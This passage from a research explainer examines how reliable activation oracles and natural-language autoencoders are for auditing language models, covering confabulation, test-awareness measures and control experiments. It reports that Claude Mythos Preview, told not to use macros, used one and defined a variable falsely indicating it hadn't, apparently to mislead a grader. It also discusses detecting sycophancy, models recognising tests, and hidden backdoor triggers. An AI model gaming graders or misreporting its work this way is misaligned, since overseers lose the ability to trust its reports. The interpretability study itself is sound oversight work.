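Text inversion doesn't explain all of the oracle's successes. The researchers steered Qwen3 with a vector for pirates, weakly enough that its text hardly changed. A language model that read the text didn't detect the steering, but the oracle did. A steering vector adds the same direction to many states, so it is probably much easier to detect than a doubt about one step of a calculation. The oracle also chose the right reason for a change of approach on 66% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the injected tokens, but there were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

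### Fairer tests and better answers

Bauer and colleagues argue that some of these evaluations made the oracles look worse than they were. Their main example is the sycophancy test, where the original oracle's tendency to answer "no" held its accuracy to 50% despite an AUROC of 0.83. The earlier researchers had reported an AUROC of 0.60. A tendency to answer "no" shouldn't affect an AUROC calculated from the oracle's scores, so it may not explain their weak result. But they used a larger model and only 20 prompts, and that few prompts gives a margin of error of roughly 0.25 either way, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

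An AUROC of 0.83 shows that the oracle's scores contain information about sycophancy, but it doesn't show where that information came from. A model that argues for the user's preferred answer may write less convincing arguments than it otherwise would. An oracle that recovered those arguments could then detect sycophancy from them, even if they never mentioned the user. Giving the same arguments to an ordinary model as text would help test this.

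Bauer and colleagues also recommend injecting the states of at least 20 tokens when the information may be spread across tokens. When asked why Qwen3-8B was about to change its approach, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's state and 2.10 with the states of the last 50. Text inversion could explain some of this improvement, because more states also give an oracle more text to recover. With 50 tokens, the oracle did better than ordinary Qwen3-8B with the full text, which suggests that it got information from the states beyond the text itself. However, unlike ordinary Qwen3-8B, the oracle had been trained to answer questions of this general kind, which may also explain its higher score.

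A fairer comparison is with a copy of the model that trains on the same questions but receives the text instead of the states. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in the project, and the copy did about as well as the oracle, but they are too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence. If the result held up, it would mean that an oracle is no better than such a copy for monitoring an unmodified model, though the oracle could still show which states contain a piece of information or help audit a different model. It wouldn't show that the states contain only text, because the copy can compute the same states internally.

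Repeated sampling can filter out many false answers. On the Taboo task, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. They kept answers to 19.4% of the questions, and 94.3% of those answers were correct, compared with 46.6% without the filter. The filter also discarded about 28 correct answers for every 100 questions. It might suit an auditor who wants a few reliable leads, but it often gives no answer to a particular question.

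Agreement between samples measures how confident the oracle is, not whether it is using the hidden state. If an oracle answered 12 to every arithmetic problem, its samples would always agree. The filter therefore works best alongside the swap test, which would detect an answer that never changes.

Bauer and colleagues' benchmark, AObench, also includes a test that injects the states of identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether the answers differ meaningfully. Their improved oracle did significantly better on this test than the original. This is good evidence that the improved oracle doesn't just repeat the injected tokens, though it could still be recovering earlier words that attention had carried into those tokens' states.

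### True themes and invented details

NLAs also tend to confabulate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims and compare them with the source. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details such as names and quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For example, the NLA described a passage about Korean historical records as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, but the passage didn't mention this Korean title for the annals of the Joseon dynasty.

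In a test on the last ten tokens of each text, claims were also more likely to be true if they appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. The team recommends giving repeated claims more weight. But repetition is not independent confirmation, because neighbouring states are similar and could lead the NLA to the same mistake.

The reconstructor's error is another, weaker clue. Deleting a true claim from a description increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. These differences were clear only on average, so the change in error from deleting one claim is weak evidence of whether that claim is true.

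These checks all test claims about the source text, but an auditor mostly wants to know how the model interpreted it. An NLA could be reliable about themes and still wrong about the model's intentions. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code), used one anyway, and defined a variable indicating that it hadn't. The NLA described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. Someone who read only the instructions and the code might well conclude the same, so an NLA that had recovered the gist of both could have inferred the motive on its own.

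NLAs do some text inversion, since their descriptions sometimes quote the source word for word. A description has fewer than 500 tokens, so it can't reproduce a long source in full, but it can still recover the theme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an NLA could make inferences beyond what the hidden state encodes.

Another useful check is how often an NLA makes similar claims that are false. The team did this for five conversations, including the Russian one, in which Opus 4.6 unexpectedly answered in another language. The NLA almost never mentioned foreign languages other than the one Opus switched to, so it was not just mentioning foreign languages at random.

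### Beliefs about being tested

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so there is no correct answer to compare with an NLA's description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead made three changes that should raise or lower the model's suspicion, and checked whether the descriptions changed in the same direction. For each transcript, they sampled 50 tokens from the model's responses and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The language model that graded the descriptions agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 examples.

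They first compared evaluations with real use. The measure flagged awareness of being tested in only 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where Opus 4.6 never wrote that it might be in a test. They then steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, and the measure rose or fell as expected. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

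Each comparison has a weakness. Evaluations and real conversations contain different text, as do the original and rewritten prompts, so both comparisons are open to Šekrst and Geld's objection about the style of benchmark problems. Steering keeps the prompt the same, but the NLA may then be describing the injected vector. All three results together are harder to explain without some connection to the model's own suspicion, but none of them isolates it.

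The percentages are also not estimates of how suspicious the model is. If each description had an independent chance $p$ of mentioning a test, the share of transcripts counted as aware would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^{50}$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, this is about 5%. The 26% rate on SWE-bench Verified would need a $p$ of only 0.6%. Descriptions from the same transcript aren't independent, but the calculation shows how strongly the result depends on the number of tokens sampled. The team recommends using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, and says its results don't show that the measure is calibrated.

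### Whether the subject model uses the information

Even an accurate reading may describe something that has no effect on the subject model's behaviour. A case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how another method can help. Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and returned to it afterwards.

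The team checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem. The model's answer drew on both its own earlier result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own. This supports the claim that the model used a result it had already calculated.

The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy at that point and not planned to deceive. The features for numbers ending in 91 don't test that interpretation.

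Changing the hidden state is a more direct test. A researcher could steer with an edited NLA description, or remove the direction for "nurse" from the subject model's hidden states and see whether its medical advice became less technical than it did after removing a random direction.

A reading model can also miss information that the subject model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model trained with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other interpretability methods can detect it.

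### Controls for a reading experiment

An auditor can run controls such as swapping the vector, asking a text-only model and changing the subject model's hidden states without knowing the right answer. Others require planted facts or matched examples, so researchers have to run them in advance, on cases that resemble the audit as closely as possible.

| Premise | Control | Result that supports the premise |
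|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on the vector | Ask the same question with no vector and with a state from an unrelated text | Accuracy falls to the level of guessing |
| The answer depends on the vector | Include cases where the claim is false | The reading model's scores separate true cases from false ones |
| It depends on more than text or guesses | Give the text to an ordinary model and, if possible, to one trained on the same questions | The reading model does better than both |
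| It depends on more than text or guesses | Use identical tokens from different contexts, with no telltale words nearby | The answer changes to fit the context |
| It depends on more than text or guesses | Fine-tune the subject model on shuffled facts that the reading model hasn't learned | The reading model names them more often than guessing would |
| The subject model uses the information | Remove or change the information in the subject model's hidden states, and compare with a random change of the same size | The subject model's behaviour changes as predicted, and the random change has much less effect |
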